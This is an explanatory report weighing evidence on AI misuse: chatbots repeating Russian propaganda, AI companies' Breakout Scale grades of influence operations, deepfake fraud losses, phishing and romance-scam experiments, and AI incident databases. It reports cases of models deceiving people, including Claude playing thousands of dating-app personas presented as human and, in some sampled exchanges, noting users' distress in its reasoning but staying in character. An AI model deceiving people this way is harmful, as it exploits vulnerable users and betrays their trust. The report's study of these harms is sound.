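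In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6 per cent of answers treated the claims as legitimate or endorsed them, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked them. Most of the rest discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, so the result may not reflect what ChatGPT users see.

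The highest rate comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on claims that mainstream outlets had not covered. Each model gave 128 answers and repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of them. But these include answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 per cent of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48 per cent and about 34 per cent.

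| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims, in three prompt styles | Claim repeated | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions | Claim supported | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war, neutral to malicious | State-attributed source cited | 11–24% |
| Demos | Claims from one propaganda site | Claim endorsed or treated as legitimate | 17% |
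| GDI | Claims without mainstream coverage | Claim repeated in any form | 70–71% |
| GDI | The same | Claim presented as true | 20–34% |

These rates don't form a trend, because the audits used different questions and measured different things. None used questions drawn from what people actually ask.

GDI also ran a small experiment in which it blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers with these sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of the 34). GDI considers the sample too small to show a difference. If a larger test gave the same result, it would suggest that these sites influence Claude's answers less than the wider circulation of the claims does.

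There is better evidence that Russian operators want to influence chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports on a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and for imitations of Wikipedia. Bloomberg found that at least three of the imitations had gone online before their hosting company blocked them. These plans provide little evidence about whether the method works.

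Propagandists have an interest in claiming that their content influences AI systems. According to UTS (2025), John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, boasted that his websites had infected about 35 per cent of the world's artificial intelligence. NewsGuard described its own result as "validating" an earlier promise by Dougan. Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so an alarming audit may help them get more money.

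*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a new language model, cites the one-third figure as the share of responses in which chatbots repeated the network's claims, but doesn't mention that every question was about one of those claims. The model's developers use the figure to justify filtering their Russian-language training data, though the filtering may well be sensible without it.

### From a false answer to a false belief

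Suppose people ask a chatbot 1 billion questions a month, and one in 100,000 concerns a claim of this kind. Suppose also that one in ten people who get a false answer comes to believe something they would otherwise have rejected.

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000 questions

At a 5% error rate: 500 false answers and 50 false beliefs

At a 33% error rate: 3,300 false answers and 330 false beliefs

The result changes about sevenfold depending on which of the two 2025 audits supplies the error rate. With either error rate, it would be a hundred times higher if one question in 1,000 concerned such a claim. Only the AI companies have the records to show how common such questions are, and Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

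Someone who asks a chatbot whether Zelensky banned Truth Social has probably already met the rumour. A false answer may confirm it, but a correct one may dispel it, and NewsGuard recorded more debunkings than repetitions. An experiment could measure the net effect by having some people check rumours with a chatbot and others with an ordinary search engine, then asking both groups what they believe. The persuasion experiments of 2025 show that a chatbot can change opinions in a conversation of several minutes, which is quite different from giving a single wrong answer about an obscure rumour.

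### How AI companies grade operations

AI companies also publish cases of propagandists using their models, and they often grade these cases on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) for investigators who have to judge an operation without knowing its aims.

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one |
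| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

The Breakout Scale records spread well because posts, platforms and news coverage are visible from the start. Investigators can grade an operation quickly, and others can check the grade. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour, so a grade can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Even Category Six doesn't require an effect, since a call for violence is enough whether or not anyone acts on it.

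Anthropic used the scale in its September 2026 report, which includes nine influence operations. It placed a Kenyan campaign in Category One. A single user had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous public comment. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user also used the same process to promote shops.

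Anthropic found that the tweets stayed inside one network on one platform, "failing to reach or influence any real people". This limited spread supports the Category One grade. The claim that no real people were reached or influenced goes further than Category One requires, since a single community can consist of real people. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't see an operation directly once the content leaves Claude.

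Anthropic assigned Category Three to an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood and linked the operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator managed about 300 fake accounts and created a front organisation that copied a real Swiss one. The operator also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. Anthropic said a higher category would require evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy, and that it could confirm neither.

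Anthropic's account of the testimony is inconsistent. The company says in the case study that it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience, but the report's list of trends includes ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". If the speakers did deliver it, its effect on a few diplomats in the room may have mattered more than the effect of all 300 accounts. The scale would not register that effect unless journalists, prominent people or governments then took up the testimony.

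*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works poorly for those that don't need a large audience. In another of Anthropic's cases, for example, operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent imitate a real activist and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they weren't talking to him. The operation received a Category Two rating, though a private conversation of this kind could put someone in Iran at serious risk without any public reach.

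The grades also depend on how strictly a company applies the definitions. Anthropic put a Malaysian operation with about a thousand fake accounts in Category Two because it used several platforms but had not spread to authentic communities. It put a Bangladeshi operation in Category Three for appearing on several platforms and channels, although it found no evidence that the operation reached a wider audience. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires several communities as well as several platforms, so the Bangladeshi operation's higher grade may not mean it had a larger audience.

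### Category Five with little AI content

None of OpenAI's earliest influence cases ranked above Category Two, according to The Decoder, and some recent ones have ranked no higher. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One spread cartoons and rumours against AI data centres. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI placed this group in Category One and did not claim that it accounted for Americans' dislike of data centres. OpenAI also placed the other group, which it called "Tech and Tariffs", in Category One. That group's posts resembled those of an operation in OpenAI's October 2025 report, but not closely enough to prove a connection.

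In October 2026 OpenAI announced its first Category Five case, a Russian operation in Latin America that it named "Dark Clark". The operators ran a fake research centre and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did, however, use it to make fake leaked documents. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who did not know they worked for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

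The category therefore rates the whole operation rather than AI's contribution to it. The same is true of the only Category Four operation in Anthropic's report, a Russian one in the Central African Republic. Its reach came largely from a radio station that the Wagner Group had created in 2017, years before ChatGPT. Claude helped write the scripts and manage the staff, which may have saved money without increasing the audience.

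The internal reports may also be unreliable, because operators who tell a superior that news outlets picked up their stories have the same reason to exaggerate as Dougan does. Investigators can check such a claim by finding the published story, but the operators' repeating it doesn't confirm it.

### Removed before they grew

Low grades may partly reflect early intervention by the companies. Anthropic points out that it often sees an operation while its operators are still planning it, before a social media company could see any posts. If Anthropic bans them at that stage, the operation's small audience is poor evidence of how large that audience would have become. This argument is reasonable in the case of the Kenyan campaign, whose target election was still at least several months away.

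Early disruption is a less convincing explanation for the small audience of a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic says it disrupted the network "early, before it could build an authentic audience". But the agency had registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers only operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had already been online for months. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which attracted little visible response. That fits the sceptics' argument about election deepfakes, that propagandists mostly lack an audience.

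The argument also depends on the ban stopping the operation. Losing access to Claude doesn't delete a website or an account on X, and the operators can move to another model. The companies could test how much early removal matters by grading each operation again six months after the ban. They could also compare operations caught within weeks with those that had run for a year. If the older ones had usually reached much higher categories, the low grades of the younger ones would be less reassuring.

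## Deepfake fraud, from one large theft to national loss figures

Realized harm is easier to count in fraud than in most other kinds of AI misuse, because victims usually know how much money they lost, and police, regulators and banks add up these losses. Nobody knows, by comparison, how many people a propaganda network has misled. AI's share of fraud losses is hard to determine, because a victim sees a message or a face and not the software that made it.

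### Fifteen transfers from Hong Kong

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a "confidential transaction". According to Fortune (2024), the employee had doubts but put them aside after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. Dezeen reported that the money went to five local bank accounts, and that the employee discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters.

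Arup later identified itself as the victim and confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", according to HRD's *Firm targeted by HK$200-million deepfake incident in Hong Kong revealed*. The company added that nobody had compromised its internal systems. Biometric Update's phrase "the Arup hack" is therefore misleading, because the fraudsters deceived a person who had the authority to pay.

A police officer told reporters that the fraudsters had taken video and audio of the real executives from YouTube and recorded the fakes in advance, and that there was no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). People often cite the case as proof that criminals can impersonate an executive in live conversation, which is much harder than playing a recording. The police had made no arrests at that point, and the public accounts don't identify the software or explain how investigators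 established what happened on the call.

The employee's early doubts are the best evidence that the call mattered, since the written message had not been convincing enough by itself. If the employee would otherwise have refused to pay, the fake call caused the whole loss. But the fraudsters might have been able to fake a call without AI. In the 2010s a gang impersonated the French minister Jean-Yves Le Drian, sometimes wearing a silicone mask on video calls, and took more than €50 million. Fraudsters have also stolen similar sums using only email. In 2015 the American technology company Ubiquiti disclosed that impostors had tricked its finance staff into sending $46.7 million from a Hong Kong subsidiary.

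These older cases show that such thefts were possible without AI, but not how often attempts would have succeeded. A comparison would need the success rates of impostors with and without deepfakes, and nobody knows how many faked calls have failed. The South China Morning Post reported that the Hong Kong police had never before seen a bogus video conference in such a scheme, so in early 2024 they had no local cases to compare it with.

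The Arup theft is also a poor guide to typical losses. This crime is usually called business email compromise, and it involves fraudsters posing as executives or suppliers to get a firm to send money. The average loss in complaints about it to the FBI in 2025 was about $123,000, and Arup lost roughly 200 times as much.

### A projection of $40 billion

The consulting firm Deloitte opened a forecast for American banks by describing the same theft, without naming Arup. It predicted that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, and gave the growth rate as 32 per cent a year.

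Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion for 2023 is almost certainly close to the total for all recorded fraud, with or without AI. Deloitte based its forecast on the 26 types of fraud that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center tracks, and the centre recorded $12.5 billion in losses that year from internet crime of every kind. Deloitte does not define AI-enabled fraud or estimate AI's share of the $12.3 billion or the $40 billion it forecasts. The $40 billion makes more sense as a forecast of all fraud losses in a world where criminals have generative AI.

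The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) makes it possible to compare the first two years of the forecast with what happened.

| Year | Losses recorded by the FBI | $12.3 billion growing at 32% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | – |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | – |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $16.2 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $21.4 billion |
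| 2027 | – | $37.3 billion |

The last row falls short of $40 billion because reaching that figure would take growth of about 34 per cent a year. Deloitte doesn't explain the discrepancy, which may come from rounding.

The forecast looks accurate so far, but that is little evidence of AI's effect on losses. Recorded losses grew by about 57 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. A forecaster who ignored generative AI could have made the same forecast by assuming that growth would slow to 32 per cent.

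Deloitte's forecast for email fraud is a better test because it is more specific. Deloitte put losses from business email compromise at about $2.7 billion in 2022, and estimated that losses from generative AI email fraud could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted the technology aggressively. In 2025 the FBI recorded just over $3 billion in losses from all business email compromise, with or without AI. That total would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach the forecast. Losses in this category, which includes the Arup theft, have grown much more slowly than losses from fraud as a whole.

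The growth rates came from the judgement of Deloitte's fraud specialists, who scored each type of fraud for its "generative AI fraud risk" and then assigned growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. That is a reasonable way to make a forecast, but the resulting $40 billion is a threat assessment. It can't be evidence that AI increases fraud, because the specialists had assumed that it would. The conservative scenario led to about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update. Recorded losses nearly reached that in 2025, two years early, but again this could have happened with a great deal of AI or very little.

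### Rises of 700 and 3,100 per cent

Deloitte supported its forecast with a reported 700 per cent increase in deepfake incidents in financial technology in 2023, a figure from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. In a separate document on digital fraud, Deloitte cited the $40 billion figure alongside a 3,100 per cent increase in fraud attempts using generative AI, also for 2023. Deloitte gave no baseline count for either increase.

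A 700 per cent increase means eight times as many cases, which could be a rise from 5 to 40 or from 50,000 to 400,000. Such a firm also counts only attempts to pass its own clients' checks. Its count will rise when it wins new clients, particularly ones that attract fraudsters, even if criminals use deepfakes no more than before.

Suppose a firm checks a million applicants in one year and finds 100 deepfakes. The next year it checks four million, and an improved detector catches twice the share of deepfakes. If the share of applicants who use deepfakes stays the same, the firm will still find 800, an increase of 700 per cent.

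Even a real increase in attempts would not be an increase in losses. A firm can count only the deepfakes it detects, and its client will usually refuse those applications. The count leaves out the fakes that get through and do the damage. Many fraudsters who pass an identity check don't steal from anyone at that point, because they want an account for moving money that they will steal elsewhere.

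Identity firms could make these percentages useful by publishing the number of checks, the number of deepfakes found and the results of running one unchanged detector on both years' data. They have a commercial reason to publicise large increases, but the increases may still be real. Deepfakes became much easier to make in 2023, and fraudsters very likely tried more of them.

### How the FBI labels a complaint

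In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints as "AI Related". It gave the label to 22,364 of about 1,009,000 complaints, or 2.2 per cent. These accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3 per cent. They made up at most about 5 per cent of the $17.7 billion in losses that the FBI classes as cyber-enabled fraud. With only one year of data, there is no trend yet.

| Type of crime | All losses, 2025 | AI-labelled losses | Share |
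|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All recorded internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

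The label means that the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints and add labels where appropriate, but they depend largely on what the victim wrote. A victim may mention AI because a voice sounded artificial, because a relative later suggested AI was involved, or because the fraudster was selling shares in an AI company.

The last possibility matters because investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of AI-labelled losses. Fake trading platforms often promise profits from an "AI trading bot". A complaint about such a platform would mention AI even if the bot did not exist and a person had typed every message. Complaints about intellectual property and counterfeiting raise a similar doubt. The FBI labelled $10.1 million of losses in that category, 38 per cent of the total, as AI-related, and the definition would cover a complaint that an AI product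 had copied the victim's work.

The label must also miss many cases. A well-written email gives the recipient no reason to suspect a chatbot, and a successful voice clone sounds like the real person. The FBI noted that total investment losses were far larger than the AI-labelled part, and took this as "demonstrating that many victims do not realize" how far AI may be involved. Victims probably do miss a lot of it, but the gap doesn't demonstrate that, because it would be just as large if the other fraudsters had not used AI.

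The two errors bias the figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is. If 30 per cent of the labelled losses involved no AI, and the label covered only 20 per cent of all losses involving AI, the true figure would be about $3.1 billion, or 15 per cent of all losses. If instead half of the labelled losses involved no AI, and the label covered 80 per cent of all losses involving AI, it would be about $560 million, or 2.7 per cent. Both results include losses that would have happened even if the criminals had not used AI, so the amount attributable to AI would be smaller.

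As with ransomware, investigators could narrow this range by examining a random sample of cases. Even if many cases remained undecided, the sample would show how often "AI Related" refers to the fraudster's sales pitch.

The other main official sources are less useful because they give no total for AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, recorded $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, up 27 per cent (Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*). It sorts its published totals by type of scam, contact method and payment method. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, reported about £1.17 billion stolen in 2024, divided into payments that customers had been tricked into making and payments they had not authorised. Its figures come from banks rather than from complaints, so they include many victims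 who never contacted the police, but banks usually don't see the conversation that led to a payment.

### Unreported losses and wrong labels

Most victims never complain to the authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimated from a survey that 6 per cent of American adults were scammed in 2025 and that scams cost adults $68 billion that year, more than four times the FTC's total. Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025), which analysed a different survey, put unrefunded losses in 2024 at $42.7 billion or more and reported that 33 per cent of adults had experienced a scam. The gap between 6 and 33 per cent probably comes mostly from what each survey counted as being scammed, since it is far too large to be a change from one year to the next.

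Surveys reach victims who did not report the scam, but their totals depend on a few very large losses. In Gallup's data the average scam cost $5,578, while 56 per cent of scams cost $500 or less. If one of 300 victims in a survey had lost $500,000, that loss alone would add nearly $1,700 to the average.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, corrected for under-reporting in another way. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), it scaled up the FBI's data to $148.2 billion for 2025, with $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about 7.1 times what the FBI recorded:

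$20.9 billion × 7.1 ≈ $148 billion

$0.893 billion × 7.1 ≈ $6.3 billion

The federation seems to have applied the same multiplier to everything, so AI's share is still 4.3 per cent. The calculation can't show whether victims of AI-assisted fraud are more or less likely to complain than other victims. The summary also says AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the larger total already includes that amount.

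Journalists have also introduced errors. The headline *FBI Cyber Crime Center Reports AI Deepfakes And Bots Stole $21 Billion* (Chaiyaporn, 2026) attributes the FBI's entire total to AI, though that total is 23 times the AI-labelled amount. The headline *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost* (Randall, 2026) uses a figure that the article gives for all fraud, not only AI-assisted fraud. The $5.47 is a firm's total cost for each dollar of fraud, so it doesn't measure how much fraudsters stole.

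A heading in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) makes a subtler mistake by calling the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It would be a floor if every labelled complaint involved AI and some unlabelled ones did too. But complaints are labelled for mentioning AI, which some may do without involving it, so the true figure could be lower.

### Clicks, compliance and money

Experiments can directly compare AI with human fraudsters. In 2024 Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people in four groups and recorded who clicked a link.

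| Type of email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and personalised by AI | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

The AI-generated emails were four and a half times as effective as the generic one, but no more effective than those written by human experts. The first comparison applies to a fraudster who could otherwise send only generic spam, and the second to a gang that already employs skilled writers. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points between AI and the experts in either direction.

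Heiding and Lermen later worked with Reuters journalists on a test with 108 older volunteers, published in 2025. They used commercial chatbots to write the emails, and about 11 per cent of the volunteers clicked. The test showed that chatbots would produce emails that deceive some older people. It could not measure uplift because no group received emails written by people. The two tests also used different emails and recruited different people, so the difference between 54 and 11 per cent does not show that older people are harder to fool.

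Someone who clicks on a link usually loses money only if they then enter a password or approve a payment, and the bank releases the money. A higher click rate may not lead to more losses. Suppose 1,000 people receive a personalised email, 540 click, and 1 per cent of those who click lose money. That is about five victims. Another 1,000 people receive a crude email and only 120 click, but those who believe it may be unusually trusting. If 5 per cent of those 120 lose money, there are six victims.

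Most of the losses in the FBI's figures come from slower schemes. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost its reported victims $7.2 billion in 2025. In a typical case, the fraudster builds trust over weeks of messages, persuades the victim to put money into a fake trading platform, and shows invented profits to encourage larger payments. These schemes take far more labour than a phishing email, and the gangs that run them, mostly in Southeast Asia, use victims of human trafficking to do the work.

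A study of these scams, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether AI could take over the conversations. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI agent. At the end, 46 per cent complied with a harmless request from the AI, and 18 per cent complied with one from the human operators. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

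That is a large difference, and a week of conversation is much closer to real fraud than a single click. But in a group this small, the gap is six people at most. Agreeing to a harmless request is also far easier than sending one's savings to a stranger. The study supports the claim that AI can do much of the conversational work at least as well as people, but it doesn't show how many more victims would pay.

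The researchers also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of the scam operations and concluded that the gangs already used language models widely. The interviews provide evidence of attempted misuse on a larger scale than any experiment could, but insiders can't easily say what their gangs would have earned without the models.

### Cheaper attempts

As in the example of the forged invoices, AI could increase losses simply by making more attempts possible. Criminals have a reason to approach someone only if they expect to take more than the attempt costs. Suppose a gang would take an average of $50 from each of 1,000 wealthy targets and 50 cents from each of a million ordinary targets.

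| Cost of a tailored approach | Targets worth approaching | Total losses |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000 wealthy people | $50,000 |
| 5 cents | All 1,001,000 | $550,000 |

Losses rise elevenfold, even though the success rate with each group stays the same. Most of the new victims would be people who previously had too little money to be worth targeting.

Real gangs are also limited by their need for bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets to receive the money, and email filters and banks may react to a sudden flood of attempts. People may also become more suspicious if they receive several tailored scams a day. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that writing was probably not what held phishers back, but that argument is weaker for investment and romance fraud, where a worker can keep up only so many conversations at once. Forced labour is already cheap, though, so some gangs may replace their workers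 with AI without much changing the number of victims.

### Twenty dating apps

The main scam case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is one such replacement. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and had to buy more with in-app coins, so long conversations made money for the studio.

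Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time. If a paid worker can write 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people working every day to match that. The studio also employed some people, and mixed their profiles with the AI ones, at about one human profile for every three AI profiles. These workers handled video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Another company's model suggested replies for them to send.

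The figure of 25,000 users measures exposure. Anthropic did not report how many of them bought coins or how much they spent, so the financial harm is unknown. Apple, Google or the payment companies could probably calculate it from their records. Anyone who paid because they believed they were talking to a real person lost money to deception, even if each payment was small. Some users also told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude had identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

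Anthropic acknowledged that the operation used no novel techniques. It resembled a 2025 case in which someone sold other scammers a bot for writing dating messages, but it was much larger. Dating sites used fake profiles and paid people to flirt with customers long before chatbots existed, so some of this harm would have happened without AI. But the number of conversations makes it unlikely that all of it would have. Other models could perhaps have done Claude's part, and the studio already used several.

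The same report's hacking cases include a different kind of fraud, in which a French-speaking criminal used Claude to help develop a shop for stolen payment cards. The shop displayed the cardholders' addresses on a map. A stolen card number exposes its owner to fraud, but money is lost only when someone uses the number, and the bank may bear that loss. Anthropic could see the shop's software but reported no total for purchases later made with the cards.

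The dating apps would barely show up in official statistics. A user who had spent $40 on coins would be unlikely to complain to the FBI. One who did might describe a dishonest dating service without mentioning AI, because the studio had instructed its personas not to reveal that they were automated.

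## AI incident databases and the count of rising harm

AI incident databases collect news stories rather than victims' complaints, so they can include cases like the dating apps, which fraud statistics would mostly miss. They cover fraud, hacking and propaganda as well as car crashes and biased software, and people often quote their totals as a measure of AI's growing harm. Booth (2026) writes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reported incidents rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022.

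### How an event becomes an entry

Members of the public submit reports, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which launched in 2020. Human editors decide which reports to admit and file all those about one event under a single incident number. They record public allegations and do not rule on every factual claim in them. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, this manual work produces better records, but additions are slow and the coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

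The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that is almost entirely automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events, of which about 1,000 concern AI. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest. The models then label each article separately, and the monitor uses the most common label. Another model merges entries that seem to describe the same event. New articles can be added to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events, so a long scandal may be counted more than once.

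MIT's tracker uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database (AIID), about 1,600 of them according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, by risk, cause and severity. Because the tracker adds no events of its own, a trend that appears in both it and the AIID counts as only one piece of evidence.

The three projects also have to decide what counts as one event. The AIID files the GTG-1002 espionage campaign as Incident 1263, with 34 reports attached. The same campaign could also be counted as a handful of break-ins, about 30 targets or 34 news reports. The reports include Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), which both give a lot of space to people who doubted Anthropic's account, so the reports can't all be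 counted as confirmations.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's definitions. In an AI incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition includes misuse and counts financial loss as harm to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so near misses are hazards.

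The AIID counts an alleged near miss as an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The AIID uses a separate term, "issue", for alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses the labels harm event, near miss and issue. It distinguishes tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly. CSET also requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm, and Hoffmann (2025) applies this requirement in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. The OECD accepts an indirect link.

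Three real cases show how much these rules matter. An asterisk marks a label that the database assigned, and the other labels follow from the published definitions.

| Case | OECD | AIID | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Incident | Incident* | Harm event |
| Forged £154 million takeover bid | Incident* | Incident | Near miss, unless someone lost money |
| Indian police chief's warning about AI-assisted hacking | Hazard* | Issue | Issue |

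In the second case, a British fraudster used ChatGPT to forge documents for a sham takeover, hoping to move a company's share price. The £154 million is the size of the fake bid and doesn't measure anyone's loss. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains its label by citing both "financial harm" and "potential economic damage", which would lead to different answers under CSET's rules.

The monitor's entry on the police warning is inconsistent. Its summary describes hackers' use of AI agents as "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the entry is labeled a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred. If the summary is right, the entry should be labeled an incident. The AIID would probably not treat a general warning as an incident, because its editors require a specific example.

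On the day it added that fraud case, the OECD's monitor also listed as a hazard a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. In November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined, so that number is not a count of harms. Even specialists can fail to separate harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. Hoffmann describes the AIID as "dedicated to tracking realized harm", and in the next sentence counts "incidents of harm or near misses". Researchers had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

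### Growth of 50 per cent a year

The AI Index publishes the AIID's count every year. The table below draws on the 2026 edition and two earlier ones, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2024) and *Responsible AI* (2025).

| Edition | Newest count | Growth on the year before | Count for the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 in 2023 | 32.3% | about 93 |
| 2025 | 233 in 2024 | 56.4% | about 149 |
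| 2026 | 362 in 2025 | 55% | 233 |

The count for 2023 rose from 123 to about 149 between the first two editions, because the AIID keeps adding older cases. If the count grew by 50 per cent a year for two years to reach 233, it would have been about 104 in 2022. That is plausible if the original 2022 figure of 93 also rose as older cases were added, so Booth's claim seems to describe the database accurately.

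These revisions can mislead people who rely on the newest figures. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, downloaded the data in January 2024 and found 87 incidents in the first half of 2023 but 36 in the second. It suggested that companies were starting to prevent incidents. The database later added about 26 more incidents for 2023. If all of them belonged to the second half, its total would be about 62, and the drop between the two halves would shrink from 51 incidents to about 25.

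The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts accidents as well as misuse. Its total would include a self-driving car hitting a cyclist by mistake, and MIT classifies only about half of its incidents as intentionally caused. Yet Stanford HAI described the count in 2024 as tracking "incidents related to the misuse of AI", and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) refers to "ethical misuse", giving fatal accidents as an example.

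All of these numbers are tiny compared with the events they stand for. The AIID recorded 362 incidents of every kind worldwide in 2025, while the FBI alone labelled over 22,000 complaints as AI-related that year. When a database captures such a small part of what happens, a slight change in that part can produce a large trend:

recorded incidents = actual events × share that journalists cover × share that reach the database

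Suppose that over two years actual events rise by 50 per cent, journalists cover a 25 per cent larger share of them, and people submit a 20 per cent larger share of the resulting stories. Recorded incidents then rise by a factor of 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 2.25, or 50 per cent a year, while actual events grow by only about 22 per cent a year. Growth in AI use, unlike growth in coverage, can lead to more actual events and more victims, even if each use is no more dangerous than before.

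There is some evidence for these distortions. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny. RockCyber, a security consultancy, cites an analysis that attributed a dip in the AIID's 2022 intake to a limit on collection. If the 2022 count would have been 130 by the database's usual standards, growth to 2024 was about 34 per cent a year. But the trend could also understate the real growth, because the recorded share falls if cases multiply faster than editors can process them.

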